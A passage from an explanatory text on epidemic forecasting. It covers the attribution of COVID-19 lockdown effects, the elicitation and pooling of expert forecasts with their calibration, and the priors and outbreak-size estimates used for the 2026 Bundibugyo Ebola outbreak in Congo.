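Bhatt and colleagues, including the four researchers who led the original study, tested that assumption when they defended its results. They first estimated R in each country as a random walk, which can rise or fall on any day and uses no information about the measures. They then used the measures, people's mobility, or both to explain the resulting curves. Lockdown still had the largest effect, whether or not the model included mobility. Mobility changed at about the same time as the measures began, and shifting the dates of the measures forwards or backwards didn't improve the match.

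This supports the original study's timing, although the estimated curve for R still depends partly on the random-walk prior. It is weaker support for attributing the fall in R to lockdown, because the second step still divides that fall between measures that began within days of each other. This step uses a shrinkage prior, which pushes small effects towards zero and leaves a few large ones, so it favours uneven splits, as the original prior did. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that unobserved changes in behaviour may confound the effects. They describe their central finding as being that "lockdown and other NPIs [non-pharmaceutical interventions] together" controlled the first wave, whereas the original abstract singled out lockdown.

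Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are the Estimated Effects of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions against COVID-19?*, compared eight model structures, including that of Flaxman and colleagues, using data on nine measures in 41 countries. Six of the models included transmission noise, which lets growth vary for reasons other than the recorded measures. The Flaxman model and one other did not. The team tested how well each model predicted countries left out of its fitting data, and how much its estimates changed when one measure was hidden. Adding transmission noise improved the predictions and made the estimates more stable. Without it, a model can explain changes in growth only through the recorded measures, so it is more likely to attribute the effect of a voluntary change in behaviour to a measure that began at about the same time.

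Sharma and colleagues then varied the data, the delays and the priors in the six models with noise. Stay-at-home orders were consistently among the least effective measures, while closing schools and universities together was among the most effective. They could not separate the effect of closing schools from that of closing universities, because governments had usually closed both at once.

These results look like the opposite of an 81% reduction from lockdown, but the two studies measured different things. Sharma and colleagues show mathematically what such an estimate means. In one simplified version of their model, the estimated factor by which a measure changes R is

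(average R on days with the measure) / (average R the model predicts for those days without it),

where both averages are geometric means. Almost every country with a stay-at-home order already had several other measures in force, so the estimate describes the order's additional effect on top of them. The formula also shows how an error can spread. If a model underestimates the effect of an events ban, it predicts too high an R without lockdown, and then overestimates what lockdown added.

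Imperial's Neil Ferguson said in a later comment for the Science Media Centre that lockdown policies had varied so much between countries that even defining the term was a problem. A prior that gives lockdown the same effect everywhere treats these different policies as if they were the same.

In December 2020, Brauner and colleagues (2020), some of whom were also on Sharma's team, wrote that large-scale measures had been effective together, but that the effects of individual measures were still largely unknown. Further waves provided more variation in timing. In January 2021, *What about that new paper estimating the effects of lockdowns etc?* (2021) quoted Flaxman's response to a study that had found no clear additional benefit from the more restrictive measures. Flaxman said there had been so many second and third lockdowns that their effects were visible "with the naked eye". Flaxman,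 Mishra and Bhatt later worked with Sharma's group on a study of the second wave, *Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions against the resurgence of COVID-19* (2021).

The evidence on individual measures is still limited. *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, a rapid review, found 22 studies of national lockdowns, 21 of them modelling studies. It rated the evidence as low and stated that such studies cannot establish whether a measure works. *Estimating the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions against COVID-19 transmission in the Netherlands* (Backer, Klinkenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives estimates of the combined effect of each set of measures in force. These estimates don't show which restriction a government should lift first, but they avoid using a prior to divide the effect between measures that began together.

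## Asking experts: what elicited forecasts of COVID-19 were worth

In the earlier cases, priors came from past outbreaks, published estimates or the modellers' own assumptions. Forecasters can also elicit a prior by asking experts what they expect and turning the answers into a probability distribution. In spring 2020, two research teams collected experts' numerical forecasts of COVID-19. Comparing these forecasts with what happened gives some idea of how good a prior the experts could have supplied.

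### From an opinion to a distribution

An interviewer asks an expert for a few quantiles, which are values that the unknown quantity has a stated probability of falling below, and fits a distribution to them. Suppose an epidemiologist thinks the average infectious period of a new disease is equally likely to be above or below 5 days, and has a 10% chance of exceeding 8 days. A log-normal distribution that matches both answers has a standard deviation of ln(8/5)/1.28 = 0.37 on the log scale. It also implies a 10% chance that the average is below 3.1 days. The epidemiologist didn't say this, so the interviewer should ask whether it sounds right and adjust the distribution if not.

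The UK government's *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data* covers four ways of asking. In the bisection method, the expert names a value that the unknown is equally likely to exceed or fall below, then splits each half in the same way. In the trial roulette method, the expert distributes chips among bins such as "2 to 4 cases" and "5 to 7 cases". With 20 chips, each represents 5% probability.

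### Asking about outcomes instead of parameters

Swallow, Birrell and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in estimation, uncertainty quantification and elicitation for pandemic modelling*, recommend asking experts about quantities that can be measured later, such as how many people a virus will kill in a given period, rather than about R0, which nobody observes directly. Alahmadi and colleagues similarly suggest asking about the size of the peak or the length of the outbreak. *elicito* (2025), a paper on a software package for elicitation, calls this approach predictive.

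The forecaster then has to translate beliefs about outcomes into a prior on parameters. Sometimes a formula is enough. Suppose an expert thinks that an uncontrolled epidemic would infect 40% of a fully susceptible town, with a 90% range from 20% to 60%. Solving the final-size equation for R0 gives

R0 = −ln(1 − z)/z,

where z is the share infected. The three values of z give R0 values of 1.28, 1.12 and 1.53. A larger z always means a larger R0, so the prior on R0 has a median of 1.28 and a 90% range from 1.12 to 1.53.

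Most models have no such formula. The forecaster can instead choose a trial prior, simulate outbreaks from it, and adjust it until the simulated quantiles match the expert's. This takes more work, but Alahmadi and colleagues point out that the forecaster can then use the same beliefs about outcomes to set equivalent priors for models with different parameters.

### Combining several experts

Experts disagree, so the forecaster also needs a way to combine their answers. Swallow and colleagues compare three common procedures, all of which start with each expert answering privately.

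- In Cooke's method, the experts also answer test questions to which the interviewer knows the answers. The final distribution is a weighted average that gives more weight to experts who did well on the test.
- In the Sheffield framework, SHELF, the experts discuss their answers and then agree on a single distribution. It should represent what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion.
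- In the IDEA protocol, the experts discuss their answers and revise them privately. The interviewer then averages the results, usually with equal weights.

Discussion can reveal evidence that only one expert knows about, but it can also lead people to defer to a confident colleague. Cooke's method avoids this, but it needs test questions that resemble the real ones, and these are hard to find when the disease is new.

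### Averaging or multiplying

A simple average of distributions is called a linear pool. Another method multiplies the distributions and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. The two methods can give very different priors. In this invented example, two experts have normal distributions for R0.

| Distribution for R0 | Mean | Standard deviation | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
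| Expert A | 2.0 | 0.30 | 1.4 to 2.6 |
| Expert B | 3.0 | 0.30 | 2.4 to 3.6 |
| Average of the two | 2.5 | 0.58 | 1.5 to 3.5 |
| Product of the two | 2.5 | 0.21 | 2.1 to 2.9 |

The average of the two experts' distributions is wider than either one because it includes their disagreement. The product is narrower than both and is centred on an R0 of 2.5, which neither expert found likely. Expert A gave only a 5% chance that R0 was above 2.5, and expert B gave only a 5% chance that it was below.

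Multiplying the two distributions is right if the experts started from the same flat prior and then studied separate evidence, such as two different groups of patients. Under Bayes' rule, the second expert's distribution then works like a likelihood from new data. Even so, two accurate distributions of this width would differ by this much less than 2% of the time, so the forecaster should suspect that at least one expert is overconfident.

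Averaging the experts' distributions is right if they used the same evidence but made different assumptions, and the forecaster thinks either could be correct. For example, both may have used the same case counts, but one took the generation interval from SARS and the other used a shorter one. Multiplying the distributions would count the same cases twice. If 18 experts read the same report and all gave expert A's distribution, averaging would leave the standard deviation at 0.30, while multiplying would shrink it to 0.07.

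Early in an outbreak, experts mostly rely on the same few reports, so averaging their probability distributions is a safer default than multiplying them. Averaging also limits the effect of an expert who wrongly gives a value zero probability, whereas multiplying rules that value out completely.

### The British survey of April 2020

Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, surveyed 140 UK experts and 2,086 laypeople, nearly all between 7 and 12 April 2020. The experts, recruited through social media, were mostly statisticians, mathematical modellers and clinicians, and 19 were epidemiologists. Each person answered four questions about the situation at the end of 2020. For each, they gave a best estimate and then a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the truth.

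| Question | Outcome | Experts' median | Laypeople's median | Experts' ranges containing the outcome | Laypeople's ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.6 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

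If people had judged their own uncertainty correctly, their ranges would have contained about three of the four outcomes on average. Experts' ranges contained 1.8, and laypeople's contained 0.5. The quarter of laypeople who scored highest on a numeracy test did only a little better, averaging 0.7. *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, based on a UK survey in March 2020, also found that health workers forecast better than other people but still underestimated the pandemic.

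Only the first outcome is a direct count. Recchia and colleagues calculated the others from Imperial College's later estimates of the fatality ratio, so an error in those estimates would affect three of the four questions. But no plausible correction would make the experts well calibrated, because they did worst on the question with a direct count.

The results also complicate the advice to ask about outcomes, which are easier to understand and check than parameters but not always easier to predict. Experts estimated the UK fatality ratio, a model parameter, better than the number of deaths. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the experts may have known the early published estimates of the ratio. The death toll also depended on what the government and the public would do over the next eight months, which nobody had measured.

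Translating these forecasts into a prior would also need care. Four million infections is about 6% of the UK population, which corresponds to an R0 of 1.03 in the final-size equation. Most published estimates that spring were above 2. The experts presumably expected restrictions to hold infections down, which the equation doesn't account for. To get a prior on R0, an interviewer would have to ask experts to forecast an epidemic without control measures.

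### Weekly surveys of American modellers

McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed a more specialized group, infectious disease modellers, about the US epidemic. They ran 13 weekly surveys between 18 February and 11 May 2020. Overall, 41 modellers took part, with about 19 answering each week.

Many of the questions asked for the smallest, most likely and largest possible values. McAndrew and Reich turned each answer into a triangular distribution, which rises in a straight line from the smallest value to the most likely one and then falls to zero at the largest. They averaged the distributions with equal weights and sent the results to health agencies every week.

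In mid-March, when the US had recorded fewer than 100 deaths, the pooled forecast gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 deaths by the end of the year and a nearly 50% chance of more than 250,000. The reported total was 336,802. Later in March, a computational model used by the federal government predicted 81,000 deaths and an end to the outbreak by early August.

In five surveys, the pool's median forecasts of deaths ranged from about 150,000 to just over 250,000. All five medians were too low, but all five prediction intervals contained the final count, partly because they were very wide. One began at 6,000 deaths, and another ended at 1.7 million. In early May, the experts' 80% interval was 118,000 to 1.2 million. According to Recchia and colleagues, users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave a much narrower interval that week, 120,000 to 460,000. It also contained the final count,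 although their median was further from it than the experts' was.

The modellers also forecast the number of confirmed cases at the end of each week. In the first four surveys, the pool's median was on average 51% too low. In the other nine, it was within 2.5% on average, though overestimates and underestimates cancel out in that average. The 90% intervals contained the count all 13 times. McAndrew and Reich suggest the intervals may have been too wide, but 13 out of 13 is weak evidence of that, since perfectly calibrated intervals would achieve it about a quarter of the time.

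Pooling made the forecasts more reliable. The pool was rarely the most accurate forecast on a given question, but it ranked in the top half 36 times out of 44. It also had a better average ranking than any expert who had completed at least ten surveys. Giving more weight to experts who had done well so far did not significantly improve the pool, because the same people did not keep doing well. This suggests that a forecaster who has only a few past answers to judge experts by should start by weighting them equally, although it was not a full test of Cooke's method.

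### Why the experts went wrong

The clearest evidence is of overconfidence. In the British survey, the experts' 75% ranges contained the outcome 44% of the time, averaged over the four questions. If their errors were normally distributed around zero, the ranges would have needed to be about twice as wide to contain it 75% of the time. This is a rough guide, because most experts erred in the same direction on deaths. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that asking for a best estimate first may have narrowed the ranges, because people tend to stay close to a number they have just given. *Improving the use of expert opinion in disease risk analysis for conservation translocations* (2026) describes an elicitation that asked seven experts for the low and high limits first, then a best guess, and finally their confidence in the range.

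Individual modellers in the US were overconfident as well. McAndrew and Reich compared them with an "unskilled forecaster" who spreads probability evenly between the lowest and highest values that anyone on the panel gave. In each of the first five surveys, the median expert's forecast of weekly cases scored worse than the unskilled forecaster's. On 16 and 17 March, 18 modellers also forecast the number of cases on 29 March. Recchia and colleagues report that 15 of them gave a largest value below the actual count of 139,061. A triangular distribution gives zero probability to anything above its largest value, so if a forecaster had used one of those 15 distributions as a prior, no data could have corrected it. The average of the modellers' distributions still gave the true value some probability because the other three modellers had.

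Anchoring, which means staying too close to a familiar number such as the latest count, could explain why the early case forecasts were about half the true count. Half the true count is what the count had been one doubling time earlier. But the modellers may also have expected growth to slow, or failed to foresee how quickly testing would expand. Their forecasts improved after 9 March, when McAndrew and Reich began giving them weekly feedback, but forecasting became easier in April anyway because growth slowed.

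Influenza forecasts provide more direct evidence of anchoring, because the experts explained their reasoning. Hoyt, Bergren and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Traditional Surveillance*, asked 114 participants at a US public health workshop in November 2024 to forecast the coming influenza season in Pennsylvania, with five minutes for each question. Hospitalizations had peaked at 200, 1,299 and 933 in the previous three seasons. Several experts said they had based their forecasts on these figures, and one wrote, "I am heavily biased to the most recent season". The actual peak was 4,318, to which the group had given a 5% probability. A simple computational model did little better, at 7%, and also gave a 21% chance of a peak below 200, which the experts thought very unlikely.

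Experts can also agree because they share sources, and pooling doesn't remove an error they all make. McAndrew and Reich asked experts what share of US infections appeared in the official count. The pooled median answers were between 6% and 16%, close to the estimates from models available at the time. Later analyses suggested that the share in early March may have been as low as 0.1%, although these analyses were also very uncertain. The experts' agreement with the published estimates was therefore little independent evidence that those estimates were right.

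A short calculation shows how much shared sources can matter. If n experts make errors of similar size, and the correlation between any two experts' errors is c, their average estimate is as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent experts. With 18 experts and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 1.9. Inviting another hundred people who read the same reports would raise it only to 2.0, so a forecaster would gain more from finding one expert with different evidence.

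### Ebola experts and prediction markets

In *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, Munday, Rosello and colleagues (2025) tested forecasts by 15 Ebola specialists, many of them working in the affected area. They interviewed the specialists during the final months of the 2018–2020 epidemic in eastern Congo. Each month, the specialists used the roulette method to forecast the number of cases in individual health zones.

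Overall, the experts' average forecast was about as accurate as two mathematical models, and no single expert did better than the average. The experts overestimated how many zones would have at least two cases but underestimated how many would have at least 20. For January 2020, they gave zero probability to 20 or more cases in the Beni health zone, which then reported 22. The method may have contributed to this, since an expert with 20 chips can't express a probability between 0 and 5%. A forecaster who uses such answers as a prior should assign a little probability to values outside the range the chips cover.

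Experts could nominate zones outside the main list, and they forecast cases in those zones better than the models did. Local knowledge may have helped. But the epidemic was ending and most zones had no cases, so the study provides little evidence about how experts and models would compare in the first weeks of an outbreak.

Prediction markets let people bet on outcomes, giving them a financial reason to be accurate. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (Dudley and Magdaleno, 2026) examined bets on US influenza and measles on the website Polymarket. The influenza market did worse than most individual models submitted to the CDC's forecasting project, and adding it to the project's combined forecast did not improve two of the three scores. For measles, a standard statistical model that used only past case counts was more accurate than the market.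 In the first influenza market, bettors placed almost 8% of the probability on cumulative totals lower than those already reported. These markets were new and attracted little money, so the results may not apply to larger ones.

### The case for asking

The main argument for elicitation is that expert forecasts may be the only ones available in the first weeks. McAndrew and Reich had their first forecasts in mid-February 2020, before any large US modelling effort was public. They could also change the questions every week to suit health officials, whereas a computational model can take a long time to adapt.

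Modellers use expert judgement anyway. Swallow and colleagues write that some UK models of COVID-19 had to rely on it, and that most of it was informal, untested and undocumented. For example, the Oxford team cited no source for its prior on the share of people at risk of severe disease. A formal elicitation might not have produced a better number, but it would have recorded who believed it, why, and how uncertain they were.

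A forecaster can also score recorded probabilities, and has reason to widen the next prior if the experts prove overconfident. A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition occurs. On 4 May 2020, McAndrew and Reich's experts forecast that Texas would average 1,358 new cases a day in mid-June if it continued to loosen restrictions, and 825 if it did not. Texas reopened more businesses, and the first forecast turned out 23% too low. The second forecast can't be checked, so the predicted effect of loosening restrictions, which is what the state needed to know, remains untested.

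## Bundibugyo virus in Congo, 2026: priors from two small outbreaks

Unlike the experts surveyed about COVID-19, who were forecasting a new virus, forecasters in May 2026 had a little past data on Bundibugyo virus. It is one of several related species that cause Ebola disease, and it has no approved vaccine or treatment. It had caused two known outbreaks, in Uganda in 2007 and in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2012, with a total of 169 cases and 55 deaths.

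On 5 May 2026, the World Health Organization (WHO) learned of a deadly illness in Mongbwalu, a mining area in Congo's Ituri province. *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease* (Akem and Oben, 2026) dates the earliest documented symptoms to 24 April and reports that a laboratory found an Ebola-type virus in 8 of 13 samples on 14 May. The governments of Congo and Uganda declared outbreaks the next day. By 14 November, Global.health's *Ebola BVD* (2026) had counted 11,407 confirmed cases and 5,572 deaths in five countries. Congo alone had reached 12,550 cases and 6,209 deaths by 2 December, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Congo's case count was 74 times that of the two earlier outbreaks combined, and about half of the confirmed patients had died, compared with a third in those outbreaks.

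### Estimating the size from deaths

Officials first needed to know how many people were already ill. By 20 May, Congo had reported 516 suspected cases, including 131 deaths, but laboratories had confirmed only eight cases. *Estimation of the size of the Ebola outbreak caused by Bundibugyo virus* (McCabe, Ebbarnezh and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from Imperial College London and WHO, estimated that 400 to 900 cases had occurred in Congo and could not rule out more than 1,000.

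One of their two methods works backwards from deaths. If a third of patients die, 131 deaths imply 397 cases, but only among people who fell ill long enough ago to have died. If cases grow at rate r, the same averaging that converted growth rates into R0 for COVID-19 accounts for the more recent patients, with u now the number of days from first symptoms to death:

deaths so far = CFR × cases so far × (average of e^(−ru) over the delay from symptoms to death).

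McCabe and colleagues took the delay from the 2012 outbreak. It follows a Gamma distribution with a mean of 11.37 days and a standard deviation of 5.41, which means a shape α of 4.42 and a rate β of 0.388 per day. The average is then (1 + r/β)^(−α), and rearranging gives

cases so far = (deaths so far / CFR) × (1 + r/β)^α.

If cases double every 14 days, the last factor is about 1.7, which raises the 397 cases to the published estimate of 678. The team could not estimate the growth rate without a series of dated cases or deaths, so they tried three doubling times and three CFR values.

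| Doubling time | Cases if CFR is 26% | Cases if CFR is 33% | Cases if CFR is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1,386 | 1,092 | 901 |
| 14 days | 860 | 678 | 559 |
| 21 days | 730 | 575 | 474 |

The three CFRs are the central estimate and the 95% limits from the 169 earlier cases. Those limits allow for chance variation among those patients, but not for ways a third outbreak might differ from the first two because of later treatment or different reporting. With a CFR of 49%, close to the crude figure for confirmed cases in November, the main estimate would fall from 678 to about 460.

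The number of Ebola deaths was also uncertain, because some of the suspected deaths probably had other causes. In an update published on 9 June, McCabe and colleagues used 240 suspected and confirmed deaths up to 27 May and assumed that 30% to 100% of them were due to Ebola. They also changed the main doubling time to 10 days. Attributing 30% of the deaths to Ebola, with a CFR of 33%, gave an estimate of 451 cases, lower than the estimate for a week earlier even though reported deaths had nearly doubled. Attributing all of them to Ebola would give about 1,500 cases. Across all their assumptions, this method gave 306 to 2,521 cases. Raising the share of deaths due to Ebola from 30% to 100% multiplies the estimate by 3.3, compared with 1.5 for lowering the CFR from 40% to 26%.

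### Estimating the size from travellers

The other method starts from infected people found abroad. Uganda had confirmed two cases in travellers from Ituri by 20 May. If travellers are as likely to be infected as everyone else in the province, then

cases in Congo = cases found in Uganda / (daily chance of travelling × days from infection to detection).

About 1,871 people a day crossed from Ituri into Uganda. Ituri has 4.39 million inhabitants, so each had a 0.043% chance of crossing on a given day. With 15 days from infection to detection, a case has a 0.64% chance of being found in Uganda, so two cases there imply 313 in Congo, with a 95% interval of 39 to 870.

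McCabe and colleagues wrote that the agreement between the two methods strengthened confidence that many cases were going undetected. The agreement only weakly supports any particular number, because an interval as wide as 39 to 870 overlaps with most plausible answers. The travel method also depends on fixed values for how people cross the border, and these mattered more than the uncertainty in the CFR.

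Kim, Mills and Donnelly (2026), in *Cross-border travel patterns affect magnitude estimates for the Ebola Bundibugyo epidemic*, changed two of these assumptions. Researchers had developed the method for air travel, where passengers usually stay abroad long enough for doctors to find the infection there. But in border surveys from March 2020, 64.7% of trips from the affected provinces to Uganda lasted less than a day, 25.9% lasted between a day and a week, and only 9.4% lasted longer. An infected person on a four-day trip will be detected in Uganda only if the trip includes the day of detection. The 15-day window therefore shrinks to about four days for such a traveller and half a day for a day-tripper. Averaged over all trips, it is

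0.647 × 0.5 + 0.259 × 4 + 0.094 × 15 = 2.8 days.

Kim and colleagues used the three imported cases known in Uganda by late May to estimate the number of cases in Congo. They estimated 460 cases if all trips were long and more than five times as many, 2,515 (626 to 6,523), with the surveyed trip lengths.

Their other change was to exclude the confirmed patients, which removed most of the information in the data. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Estimating the size of an Ebola outbreak*, colleagues in Uganda told the researchers that these patients had crossed the border to seek medical care. They travelled because they were ill, which breaks the assumption that infection doesn't affect travel. With no exported cases left, the method gives only an upper limit of 1,610 cases with the surveyed trip lengths, or 294 if all trips were long. Kim and colleagues add that the limit would rise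 if illness made people less likely to travel for other reasons. The estimate of 2,515 is therefore best read as showing how much trip length matters.

### CDC's priors

On 5 June, CDC published *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (Mooring, Koval and colleagues, 2026), which projected the outbreak's size in late August. The projections came from a branching process, which starts with one infected person and randomly draws how many people each case infects and when. A supplement, *Model parameters and assumptions for branching process model of Ebola disease outbreak*, lists each prior and its source.

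| Quantity | Prior | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Median about 2.5 | Published estimates for Ebola, which vary widely |
| Variation in how many people each case infects, k | Flat from 0.02 to 2.20 | Ebola, not specific to Bundibugyo |
| Time from infection to symptoms | Flat from 5.7 to 11.3 days | Bundibugyo |
| Average generation interval | 13.3 to 17.4 days, if symptoms start after 8.5 days | Serial intervals for Ebola, not specific to Bundibugyo |
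| Time from symptoms to recovery | Flat from 9.9 to 10 days | Bundibugyo |
| Time from symptoms to death | Flat from 9 to 11.4 days | Bundibugyo |
| CFR | Beta(13.2, 26.8), mean 33%, 95% range 19.5% to 48.1% | Bundibugyo outbreaks of 2007 and 2012 |

The prior for R0 is derived from a log-normal prior, with median 2.87, on the average number of people a case would infect if nobody recovered early. Patients in the model stop infecting others once they recover, so the median for R0 is about 13% lower, at 2.5.

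CDC was more cautious about the CFR than McCabe and colleagues. Its prior was Beta(13.2, 26.8), a distribution for an unknown proportion that carries the same weight as 13.2 deaths among 40 patients. CDC therefore gave the 169 cases from the two earlier outbreaks about a quarter of their full weight. This leaves some room for a new outbreak to differ and widens the 95% range from 26–40% to 19.5–48.1%.

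The prior for the time to recovery, by contrast, is too narrow. CDC used the range of published central estimates for Bundibugyo, which differed by only a tenth of a day. Two estimates from small outbreaks can agree by chance, so the gap between them is a poor measure of uncertainty about the true value.

### Why one death count could not change R0

Mooring and colleagues calibrated the model to the number of deaths by 24 May. The true number was unknown, as Congo had reported 10 confirmed deaths and 223 suspected ones, so the team tried 50, 100 and 200. They ran simulations until they had 500 that reached the assumed number by 24 May and had their first death at least a month earlier.

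The R0 values in the accepted simulations were "nearly identical to the input assumption". With 50 deaths, their median was 2.51 and half lay between 2.27 and 2.82. The calibration was informative about the starting date, whose median was 19 February with 50 deaths, 8 February with 100 and 29 January with 200.

A single total can't determine both how fast an outbreak grew and when it began. With CDC's average generation interval of about 15 days, cases double roughly every 11 days if R0 is 2.5, and a hundredfold increase takes about 75 days. If R0 is 1.37, cases double in a little over a month, and the same increase takes about 220 days. Both can produce 50 deaths by 24 May if the slower outbreak began the previous autumn. The condition on the first death excludes only outbreaks that grew very fast. Counts from several dates would have helped estimate the growth rate, as long as testing stayed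 the same.

Mooring and colleagues correctly wrote that their analysis gave no evidence of an unusually large R0, but the calibration could hardly have provided evidence of an unusually large or small value. They acknowledged that R0 might be higher or lower than they had assumed, and that estimating it required better data on changes over time.

### The dispute over R0

On 17 June, the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) objected in its *Overview of available modelling evidence to inform the scale and potential spread* (2026) that CDC's R0 was high compared with an estimate of 1.37 (0.85 to 2.02) from the 2012 outbreak of the same virus, and that the projections might therefore be too large. If CDC's accepted R0 values are roughly log-normal, the probability they assign to an R0 of 1.37 or less is about 1 in 10,000. A prior that nearly excludes the best estimate from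 the same species needs a strong reason, and the only support in the supplement is the wider Ebola literature.

The 2007 outbreak also points to a lower value. *Estimated Transmissibility and Case Fatality Rate of Bundibugyo Virus, Uganda, 2007* (de Padua and Akhmetzhanov, 2026) reanalysed 110 cases from that outbreak with a renewal model and estimated R at 1.55 before control measures and 0.50 (0.17 to 1.15) after them. The study appeared in October, too late for CDC to use. It had to use the timing of transmission from another Ebola species.

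The estimates imply that different shares of patients must be isolated to bring R below 1, if isolation prevents all transmission from them. The last column gives these shares, calculated with the herd immunity formula, 1 − 1/R0.

| Source | R0 or early R | Interval | Share to isolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC, calibrated to 50 deaths | 2.5 | 1.8 to 3.4 (95%, if log-normal) | 60% |
| 2012 outbreak | 1.37 | 0.85 to 2.02 (95%) | 27% |
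| 2007 outbreak, before control | 1.55 | 1.02 to 2.36 (95%) | 35% |
| Epiforecasts, 13 June 2026 | – | 1.29 to 3.06 (90%) | 22% to 67% |

The Epiforecasts range comes from *BVDOutbreakSize* (2026), by a group that includes modellers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. The group fitted a single renewal model to suspected and confirmed cases and deaths, and to the cases and deaths exported to Uganda. The priors came from McCabe and colleagues, except that the delay from symptoms to death came from a reanalysis of the 2012 patient records. Genetic data limited how long ago the outbreak could have started, which helps with the trade-off between growth and starting date. Even so, the range included both ECDC's 1.37 and CDC's 2.5, so it could not settle the dispute.

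Two outbreaks are also too few to rule out a much higher R0 in a third. Applying the formula for a new island in the Zika example to the logarithms of the two past values, 1.37 and 1.55, gives a 95% range for the third outbreak's R0 of about 0.4 to 5.7, even if both past values were known exactly. A forecaster could narrow this range with information from other Ebola species, as CDC did, but a prior with a median between 1.5 and 2.5 and a wider spread would have represented both kinds of evidence better.

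Later evidence on early growth favours CDC's value. *Early epidemiological and spatial assessment of the Bundibugyo virus outbreak 2026* (Ebengo, Akilimali and colleagues, 2026) uses detailed case and testing records to estimate an early doubling time of about 10 days. With CDC's generation interval, that implies an R0 of about 2.8. A shorter generation interval would give a lower R0, and rapid changes in testing make early growth hard to measure. For instance, confirmed cases rose from 134 to 695 in the two weeks to 12 June, but *Update on Ebola Bundibugyo Outbreak* (Harvard Humanitarian Initiative, 2026) attributes the rise mostly to better case finding, contact tracing and testing.

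Growth was slower in the summer. Confirmed cases in Congo rose from 1,000 on 24 June to 4,665 on 12 August, doubling about every 22 days, which corresponds to an R of about 1.6. Part of that increase came from officials merging provincial records. An R of 1.6 is consistent with an R0 of 2.5 if control measures prevented about a third of transmission, or with an R0 of 1.6 if they prevented none. The summer counts alone therefore can't show whether CDC's prior was too high.

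### The scenarios and what happened by August

Mooring and colleagues projected the outbreak to 22 August under four levels of isolation, starting on 24 May. In the simulations, isolated patients entered isolation an average of two days after symptoms began and then infected nobody. The table shows the share of simulations that reached each size, assuming 50 deaths by 24 May. The figures for 95% isolation come from ECDC's summary.

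| Patients isolated | 10,000 or more cases | 20,000 or more cases | 4,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 85% | 65% | 69% |
| 50% | – | 17% | 22% |
| 70% | 6% | 1% | 3% |
| 95% | 0% | 0% | – |

The assumed number of deaths also mattered. With 70% isolation, the chance of at least 10,000 cases rose from 6% assuming 50 deaths to 42% assuming 200. R0, whose prior the data could not update, had a similarly large effect. Assuming 50 deaths and 70% isolation, none of the simulations with an R0 below the median reached 2,000 deaths, but 20% of those above it did.

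*Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026), from the European Society of Clinical Microbiology and Infectious Diseases, reports 5,514 confirmed cases and 2,642 deaths in Congo by 22 August. The headline projection, a 65% chance of at least 20,000 cases, applied only if 20% of patients were isolated and nothing else changed, so the much lower case count doesn't necessarily contradict it. Like CDC's 2014 scenarios for West Africa, the projection came without a probability that its condition would hold.

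Confirmed cases are also only part of the total that the model projects. In August, Yap Boum of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention said experts estimated that only 30% to 40% of cases were being detected (*Ebola outbreak may be three times the official size*, Health Policy Watch). One reason Boum gave is that Bundibugyo is harder to tell apart from other illnesses because it causes milder symptoms than the Zaire species, without the bleeding. At that detection rate, 5,514 confirmed cases would mean about 14,000 to 18,000 in total. With 20% isolation, the model gave a 20% chance of between 10,000 and 20,000 cases.

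The death toll makes the more hopeful scenarios unlikely. In simulations with 70% isolation and 50 deaths by 24 May, 90% had fewer than 2,000 deaths by 22 August. Congo had confirmed 2,642 by then, so isolation probably fell well short of 70%. No one has published the share of patients isolated within two days, but WHO reported in October that 264 of 372 recent deaths had occurred in communities and the other 108 in treatment centres. The outcome fits either CDC's R0 with poor isolation or a lower R0 with even less effective control.

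The outbreak stopped growing exponentially in mid-August but continued, with Congo confirming an average of about 490 cases a week between 12 August and 2 December. CDC's scenarios held isolation constant and left out changes in behaviour, such as people avoiding contact with the sick, so they could not represent growth that later levelled off. ECDC had warned that CDC's method suited the early stages of an outbreak and might overestimate cases over longer periods.

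A different assumption, that growth would keep slowing, led to projections that were too low. *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections of Bundibugyo Virus* fitted standard growth curves to the counts up to 14 July, when Congo had 2,073 confirmed cases. Its scenarios for 14 January 2027 ranged from about 2,435 to 10,839 cases, but the real count passed the highest by mid-November, two months before that date. The curves that best matched the past data included the Gompertz curve, in which growth keeps slowing until the total levels off. Gompertz fits had underpredicted the later total in all four of the study's checks. Using a curve with a built-in end to the outbreak has much the same effect as assuming a declining R, which misled forecasters in North Kivu.

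### Updating the case fatality ratio

The CFR seems easier to learn than R0, because each confirmed patient either dies or survives. The Beta prior also makes the calculation simple. After d deaths among n patients, Beta(a, b) becomes

Beta(a + d, b + n − d),

with mean (a + d)/(a + b + n). On 2 June, Congo had 363 confirmed cases and 62 confirmed deaths. Adding these to CDC's prior gives Beta(75.2, 327.8), and the mean drops from 33% to 19%. The 95% credible interval is 15% to 23%.

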